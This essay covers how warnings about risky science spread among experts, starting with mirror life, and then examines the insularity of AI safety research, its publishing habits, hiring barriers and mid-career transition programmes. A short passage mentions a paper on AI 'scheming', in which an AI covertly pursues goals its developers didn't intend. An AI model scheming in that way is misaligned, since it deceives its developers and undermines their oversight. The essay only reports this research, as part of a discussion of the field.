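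The warning then spread through professional bodies. AAI (2025), the American immunologists' association, told members that some of their colleagues were among the authors. Meetings followed in Paris, in Manchester and at the US National Academies. In *Opening remarks* to the National Academies workshop, Smith (2025) explained that his organisation, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, was supporting the event. The authors had helped to found this non-profit, with money from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and others. The fund also supported a meeting of more than 125 people hosted by two American universities. These meetings are therefore weaker evidence of spontaneous interest than they might seem. According to *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025), however, the university meeting focused on how to govern the science as it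 developed, not on whether it should ever go ahead.

By spring 2026, UNESCO had recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and the Sloan Foundation and other philanthropic funders had announced that they wouldn't pay for research leading to a mirror microbe. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers had issued a brief on the risks. Even so, Ireland (2026) reported in July in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that prevention was proving harder than people might expect. Nield (2026) reports in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* that the detection research suggested in the *Science* article has begun to produce results.

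The remaining disagreement is mostly about where to stop. Adamala and others would stop short of building mirror ribosomes, which would let a mirror cell make its own proteins. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, wants to develop them because they could make medicines more efficiently, and he considers them a long way from a living organism. Andrew Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas, doubts the danger, arguing in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would compete badly and be unlikely to survive well.

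Nobody can settle the question directly without building the organism. It would help to know how many of the experts consulted in private remained unconvinced, since 38 authors out of 45 experts would be much more impressive than 38 out of 200. But even someone who sides with Ellington can learn from how the group persuaded its colleagues.

### A field that built its own institutions

AI safety researchers have mostly relied on their own institutions, as Transformer described in its 2025 investigation of the field's insularity. Some academics took up the subject fairly early, such as Stuart Russell, who founded a research centre at Berkeley in 2016. But federal agencies had little interest in funding the work, so researchers turned to private donors, many of them connected with EA. Coefficient Giving alone has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition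 to advanced AI. A small circle of donors with similar views also pays for many of the programmes that train new researchers.

Researchers often publish on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in reasoning and AI, or on its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. Joining the Alignment Forum requires earning "significant trust" from existing members, for example by posting good work on LessWrong. Doing alignment research for a living isn't enough, so a professor who has published on the subject for years may still have to prove themselves on a website that many of their colleagues distrust.

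This arrangement harms the research as well as the field's reputation. Language-technology researchers complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, don't engage with mainstream academic venues and so tend to reinvent existing methods. A 2025 paper on AI "scheming", meaning an AI's covert pursuit of goals its developers didn't intend, raises the more serious concern that a small set of overlapping authors who already expect powerful AI soon may over-interpret what models do, much as researchers once did with apes that seemed to use language. Many people in the field accept the general criticism. When a survey asked 17 prominent AI safety experts about the community's mistakes, their main complaints included "being too insular", according to a later article in Transformer.

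David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote in 2023 about why AI safety researchers outside universities don't publish in machine learning venues. Krueger had heard three main reasons:

- The people they want to talk to already work with them.
- They don't know how to write ML papers.
- They are too busy, and nobody wants to do it.

These reasons come from one professor's summary of conversations, so we can't tell how common each one is. Not knowing how to write an ML paper is the easiest problem to fix, since an academic co-author can help. The belief that everyone worth talking to is already a colleague is harder to change, because researchers who never present their work elsewhere won't meet the people who would prove them wrong.

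The field has good reasons for its habits. AI changes quickly, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Someone who expects AI to transform the world within two years may not want to spend weeks polishing a manuscript. Familiar collaborators are also quicker to vet. Peer review in computer science can be poor, because overworked reviewers increasingly pass the job to ChatGPT, whereas researchers who post on LessWrong get detailed comments within days.

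Submitting a paper to a conference takes time, but it needn't delay the paper's release, since machine learning researchers of every kind post papers online before review. Speed is therefore a weaker reason to skip conferences than it seems. Even if reviewers catch few errors, conference publication reaches people who would never read LessWrong. Machine learning researchers prefer technical material from their peers, and some judge the whole field of AI safety by the forum's stranger posts. Safety researchers can reasonably skip conferences if they only want to inform close collaborators, but they probably need to submit their work if they want the profession to take the risk seriously.

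Physicists can usually give a colloquium about nuclear weapons without permission from the people who make them, but many of the best-placed insiders in AI work for companies that restrict what they publish. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers for anything unflattering, and said these checks affected which projects people were willing to start.

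Academic interest has grown anyway. Naomi Saphra, the Harvard researcher who compared the field's recruiting to religion, also calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" among computer science students. The growth may be due more to the arrival of powerful AI than to a change in how safety researchers publish. The separate institutions may also have been necessary at first, because if researchers had waited for universities to welcome them, there might have been much less safety research to publish when AI became powerful.

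### What insiders can and can't do

A respected insider clearly helps but isn't enough. Von Hippel had the right credentials when he called on physicists to act, but few responded until the coalition began visiting their departments and holding a second meeting for anyone interested. The Purdue chemists published their warning in one of the world's leading journals, but it had little effect for nearly 30 years. In both cases, someone later did the slow organisational work of taking the message to particular people.

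Outsiders can get a hearing too, as Rappert and Dando did with biologists. They never asked the biologists to give anything up, so it is harder to judge whether they could have persuaded them to. In five of the seven South African seminars, participants questioned the organisers' aims, and some saw bioterrorism as an American preoccupation. Local speakers might have met less suspicion, though Gould's involvement didn't prevent it.

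It also seems to help when the risk comes from the field's own work. Synthetic biologists could see that mirror life would come from their own laboratories, whereas a general warning about misuse let Rappert and Dando's audiences blame terrorists or other countries. But AI is a counterexample. The danger comes from the systems that machine learning researchers build, and the profession was still slow to take it seriously. The apparent remoteness of the danger explains only part of this, since mirror life is remote too.

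How much people are asked to give up may explain more of the difference. A physicist can write to Congress without changing anything in the laboratory. The scientists who warned about mirror life asked colleagues to give up one distant project, but most of the useful related work could continue. A machine learning researcher who took the strongest warnings about AI seriously might have to oppose the main aim of their employer, or of the whole field. Early, narrow requests are easier to grant, which is a reason to raise a risk before many careers and companies depend on the technology.

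A profession can also miss a danger because another profession has the knowledge that reveals it. Chemists in 2019 didn't know how far synthetic biologists had got with artificial cells, biologists didn't know how large the chemists' mirror molecules had become, and neither group had asked an immunologist. Each field has its own journals and conferences, so these wouldn't necessarily have brought them together. A funder looking for catastrophic risks paid someone to investigate, and he took the question from one field to the next. This didn't require Relman and Glass to join EA, but it did require an EA-linked organisation to have staff who could follow the science.

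## What happens after technical professionals become interested

The biologists who warned about mirror life could act on the warning in their own laboratories. People doing AI safety outreach often hope that those they reach will change jobs, which is a bigger step. An engineer can decide to help after a call like those Arkose held and still contribute nothing a year later because no organisation has hired them.

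How much an interested engineer adds depends on the vacancy. If an employer already has several good candidates, hiring the engineer improves the work only by the difference between them and the next-best candidate. If the post would otherwise stay empty, the engineer adds everything they do in it. AI safety seems to have both kinds of vacancy.

### Hundreds of applicants and empty posts

In 2026 two experienced professionals who were trying to move into AI safety published two rounds of interviews about hiring in the field. The first round consisted of seven interviews and one written reply from people who run organisations or hire for them. The second added 25 interviews, 18 with experienced professionals who were trying hard to enter the field and seven with organisation leaders and people who match candidates to jobs.

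The professionals had about 15 years' experience on average. One went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a post managing a small team, including two work tests that took eight hours in total. Employers were struggling too, with one organisation receiving 670 applications for a single special projects post. Reading each application once, at five minutes each, would take about 56 hours. At the 30 seconds each that one interviewee reported, it would take less than six hours but leave time for little more than spotting familiar names. Yet interviewees also described posts that stayed open for months, and some employers preferred leaving a post empty to risking hiring the wrong person.

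The interviewers found most of the 18 through responses to their first article, which had argued that the field's hiring routes might be failing. People who had struggled had the most reason to respond. The interviewers also didn't separate people who had entered the field from those still trying. The interviews therefore show how hiring can go wrong, but not how often. They are also better evidence about managers, operations staff and communicators than about engineers, although some of the 18 came from technology.

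A job can attract hundreds of applications and still stay vacant for a long time if few applicants can do it. One hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people per round who looked ready to advance. But another organisation found that candidates with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. AI-written applications make CVs even harder to trust. In its *Half-year update* for late 2025, 80,000 Hours reported that its job board was sending employers more low-quality candidates than in 2024. The board still supplied about a fifth of the top candidates at the 45 organisations that gave usable answers.

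The research fellowship MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found another cause, a shortage of senior people at technical organisations who can supervise newcomers. Each supervisor can take on only a few before the quality suffers. Employers therefore look for people who need little supervision, and rely heavily on recommendations from people who have worked with the candidate. Experienced outsiders might eventually ease the shortage by becoming supervisors, but nobody in the field has worked with them yet.

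Whether employers are too cautious depends on how much harm a bad hire does. Suppose a candidate has an 80% chance of working out, and the employer would need six months to discover a mistake. If a bad hire does as much harm each month as a good one does good, the expected gain from hiring now is 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 6, or 3.6 months of good work, compared with nothing from an empty post. The gain disappears only if the monthly harm from a bad hire is at least four times the benefit from a good one, which is plausible for a chief executive but hard to imagine for a web developer. Waiting might produce a better candidate, but for people who expect AI to transform the world within two years, an eight-month search uses up a third of the time they think they have.

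### How familiarity becomes an entry requirement

Three organisations in the 2026 interviews had trouble judging credentials from other fields. For example, an engineer who has managed safety at a chemical plant for 15 years might apply to run operations at an AI safety organisation. The recruiter has a few minutes for each CV and looks for things that are quick to recognise. If the recruiter has worked mainly in EA or academia, those might include a research fellowship, a LessWrong post or a reference from a mutual acquaintance. The recruiter may not know whether the plant's accident record is good.

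If the engineer gets an interview, the questions may favour insiders too. Five people on the hiring side described questions meant to test values that instead measured familiarity with the community, such as which events and programmes candidates had attended and which terms they knew. The engineer may then be rejected without being told why, and can't tell whether the problem was skill, vocabulary or bad luck. Nine candidates said they didn't know which signals mattered. One experienced product specialist was advised to build something to show initiative, but nobody could say what would count.

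gergo (2025), in *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles (FBB #5)*, calls the missing ingredient "context". The post lists dozens of things a candidate might need to know, including terms such as "moral patienthood" and "scout mindset", the main books, the field's best-known opponents and the history of FTX. One skilled professional applied to be chief of staff at Open Philanthropy, failed in the first round and couldn't understand why. After attending an EA conference, the same person told gergo: "Oh, I get it now." Someone active in EA would pick up much of the list without trying.

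Many paid roles in the movement are filled without an open competition. gergo guesses 30–50%, while Conor Barnes of 80,000 Hours, replying to the post, guesses more than 80% for senior hires and about 20% for junior ones. These guesses fit the first round of the 2026 interviews, in which nearly every organisation indicated that personal connections were the most common way to hire. If Barnes is right, a recent graduate has a better chance of getting in by answering an advertisement than someone with 15 years' experience.

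Professionals may therefore have to join the community to enter the field, even when the original outreach didn't ask them to. Marais (2026), a freelance web designer and developer, describes this in *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*. Marais was already concerned about how AI was changing web design, and began to worry about existential risks after watching a video. Marais took an introductory EA course, volunteered on two website projects and attended EA events. At a conference in London, people advised Marais to become more visible and to signal commitment to the field's goals. After six months of treating paid work as a side project, Marais had promising leads but no contract.

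Even a programme for outsiders may expect them to know the field already. The organisers of Lateral Workshop, a three-day event in Berkeley in September 2026 for mid-career and senior professionals, criticised employers for relying on in-group signals. But they required a working knowledge of AI safety, which applicants could show by having taken a BlueDot course or being keen readers of LessWrong. More than 700 people applied. Jacob reports in *Lateral Workshop applications* that the organisers interviewed nearly everyone who could explain the field's priorities clearly, and that most unsuccessful applicants hadn't absorbed them. The requirement is reasonable because a three-day event can't teach everything from the beginning, but it means somebody else has to provide the first few months of learning, and at present that is often the community.

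Insiders also struggle to get hired, so unfamiliar signals can't be the whole explanation. In *Applying to EA orgs*, a recruiter who had already held four part-time EA jobs and served on an EA organisation's board reports needing 16 applications and more than 100 hours of searching to get a post.

### Whether to screen for shared values

Employers have good reason to look beyond professional skill. *Organizational alignment* argues that hiring people who share an organisation's goals matters more when those goals are hard for others to see and measure. A sales team can check its revenue every month, but a safety research group may wait years to learn whether its work reduced any risk, and meanwhile its staff make many choices that nobody can easily check. A commenter on *EA organizations often underrate experience relative to “intelligence” and “value alignment”* warns that hiring people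 with different values can cause an initially insignificant drift that becomes significant over time.

A former organiser of an AI safety group in Australia and New Zealand, replying to the first round of interviews, thought an accountant might be happy to remain an accountant. But in other roles, an employer who ignores values and strategic understanding may later have to limit how far the recruit can be promoted. The same person doubted a claim from several interviewees that a competent senior professional can learn enough about AI safety in weeks. At one organisation, a senior recruit with no experience of the field did learn what was needed within weeks and made the organisation much more efficient, but one case doesn't show that this usually works.

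One argument against heavy screening is that the movement is short of experienced people. *Hiring non-EA talent* points out that only a small percentage of people in EA have worked as managers, so an employer who looks only there has few good managers to choose from. Screening can also measure how well candidates know the movement's vocabulary instead of how much they care about preventing a catastrophe. A newcomer who doesn't know the usual words may care more than a regular at conferences who does.

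David Kristoffersson, a hiring manager at a small AI safety and governance group, told gergo that he wanted candidates to take AI risk seriously and to have thought about it, but didn't mind whether they knew terms such as "takeoff speed". This seems the right distinction, though it still excludes people who reject the ideas. Excluding them is reasonable when hiring someone to set strategy, but harder to justify when hiring someone to maintain the computers.

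Commitment is difficult to measure fairly because the usual evidence for it is unpaid time. In *From comfort zone to frontiers of impact*, Chapman describes starting to move into existential-risk work at 57, after 30 years of leadership experience. By the end of 2024, the move had taken about 740 hours (more than 18 weeks of full-time work), meetings with some 140 people and 21 job applications. Chapman became operations director at MATS in June 2025, so persistence can lead to a job. However, a parent with a mortgage may be just as committed but unable to spare the time. One commenter on Marais's account had a mentor who was leaving the field because of family obligations and the need to earn a living.

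A commenter on *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* called commitment filters "underrated", but conceded that family responsibilities stop some people however committed they are. Filters that rely on unpaid work partly favor people with savings and free evenings. Paying candidates for tests and trial projects would reduce that bias, though it wouldn't help someone who can't leave home for a week-long trial.

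Other complaints are harder to assess. Geoffrey Miller, a commenter on gergo's post, thought that EA and AI safety organisations were biased against older people and that they expected left-leaning political values. Patrick Gruban, who had just turned 50, replied that this hadn't been his experience, and that people were receptive to his ideas if he was open to theirs.

### Engineers and researchers when AI writes the code

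Technical people may face less of this screening. gergo thinks context matters least in empirical technical research, information security, operations and communications, and most in strategy, fundraising and management. The 2026 interviews cast some doubt on including operations and communications in the first group, since experienced people in those fields still found it hard to get in.

Researchers also have a clearer route. Lateral Workshop describes one that runs from a BlueDot course through a technical bootcamp and a part-time research project to a MATS fellowship and a junior research post, but an operations specialist takes the BlueDot course and then has to "get hired, somehow". Of the researchers who stayed on for MATS's spring 2024 extension phase, 61% were working full time on AI safety within five months. They had already won places on a research fellowship, so an engineer who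 has just become interested should expect worse odds. The interviews with experienced professionals provide no comparable figure for managers or communicators.

Zurek (2026), in *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, counted the main skills in AI safety and security jobs on the 80,000 Hours board between March 2023 and March 2026. A job can require several skills, so the categories overlap. The table leaves out some skills, including management, the most common skill in leadership jobs (52%).

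| Main skill | All 3,654 posts | 645 posts at AI companies | 349 leadership posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 43% | 37% | 9% |
| Software engineering | 21% | 39% | 3% |
| Information security | 19% | 49% | 6% |
| Policy | 24% | 14% | 34% |
| Operations | 19% | 7% | 36% |

AI companies accounted for nearly half of the information security posts, so a security engineer who wants to help will probably find much of the work at companies that some people in the field think should slow down. Technical skills were rarely among the main requirements for leaders, although a director might still need to understand the research. The figures leave out jobs that weren't advertised on the board, and a large number of advertisements doesn't prove that employers had trouble filling the jobs.

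Zurek's count combines three years of postings, so it can't show how AI coding tools have changed demand. The MATS interviews give some idea. Some teams at leading AI companies said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, and teams were moving towards AI agents that build whole software features. Senior engineers got much more out of these tools than junior engineers, who often accepted poor code that somebody later had to rewrite. Senior engineers noticed when the AI had designed something badly and told it how to improve the design.

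Employers still wanted researchers who could run experiments quickly within an existing research programme. But they expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people for technical tasks and more people who could choose worthwhile problems and direct AI systems. They also wanted engineers who could navigate a large, unfamiliar codebase, coordinate with other teams, and judge whether code was for a quick experiment or had to last. Machine learning courses remained useful but didn't teach much of these skills.

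These forecasts date from late 2025 and may already underestimate the pace of change. They also assume that AI will take over routine work before it acquires good judgement, which nobody can guarantee. MATS said it hadn't formally checked how accurate its 2024 report on talent needs had been, but that the roles it described still seemed sound.

If the employers are right, outreach should pay more attention to experienced engineers. Some of them may be able to help without entering the AI safety community. At leading AI companies, turning safety research into working products takes years of software experience and knowledge of the company's own systems, so the companies usually fill these jobs from their existing staff. Persuading an engineer who already works there may therefore achieve more than training an outsider.

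### Routes for mid-career people

Experienced people usually have more to lose than students. *On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent* argues that they need at least two years of job security, a role that will impress future employers, and at least about half their previous pay. It adds that large funders offer these things to their own staff but give other organisations grants too short to do the same. In a discussion of *My Mid-Career Transition into Biosecurity*, a programmer who had made such a move guessed that the most common obstacles were fear of loss and too little financial slack. Those obstacles would apply equally to chemists and ventilation engineers.

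Transition grants can cover some of the financial risk of changing careers. BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* reports $5.3 million awarded across 84 grants for work on AI safety or biosecurity, an average of about $63,000. Recipients must work full time on the transition and show that they have already begun it, for example through research or writing, so the grants help people who have found the time to start. BlueDot can't send grants to people in India or China, and it hasn't published how many recipients found jobs. Open Philanthropy's *Support for career development and transitions* lists another $6.7 million for individuals between 2022 and 2024, also without outcomes.

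The organisers of Praxis, an invitation-only workshop, searched competition results for the best debaters of the past decade, invited them to two days of talks on AI safety, and then helped those who were interested with applications. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* recommends trying the same with mathematicians and physicists, followed by a transition grant and an introduction to a possible co-founder. Inviting people based on their existing record avoids the signal problem at first, but they will face it when they apply for jobs. One commenter worried that brilliant debaters might persuade the field to adopt the wrong strategy.

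Other programmes offer time with people already in the field. BlueDot's *Context Week* brought 24 people to Berkeley for four days in 2026 to read, debate and draft career plans, though some already worked in AI safety. LISA's *Saturday AI Safety Studio* runs meetups and co-working sessions for mid-career professionals, which should suit people who can't leave their jobs. Successif's *Challenges from career transitions* reports more than 400 advising sessions with over 200 mid-career and senior professionals. It says certain common practices helped most of them make the transition, but gives no figures for the jobs they found.

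Founder matching has produced the most tangible result so far. Catalyze's *AI Safety Research Organization Incubator* describes a plan to pair safety researchers and engineers with experienced entrepreneurs and generalists. Catalyze Impact later announced that eleven organisations took part in its pilot in the winter of 2024–25, and that some had received initial funding. New organisations can create jobs, though it is too early to know how many of the eleven will last. Five of the professionals interviewed in 2026 had begun building something of their own after months of trying the usual routes.

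One interviewee suggested copying the former Presidential Management Fellowship in the United States. Candidates took a single assessment of basic skills such as writing and analysing problems, and every federal agency recognised the result. Those who passed had two paid years to find out whether government work suited them. A similar scheme would give AI safety employers a shared measure of candidates' skills and give recruits the security they want. But the fellowship served one employer, the federal government, whereas dozens of independent AI safety organisations would have to agree on a test and fund the posts.

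Short paid contracts need much less coordination. Another commenter on gergo's post connects lobbyists with 20 to 40 years' experience to organisations that need help on a particular policy, and doesn't expect the lobbyists to join the EA community. An organisation could similarly hire a security engineer for a month to examine its systems. It would get some useful work even if the engineer never came back, and both would have a much better idea of whether a permanent job made sense.
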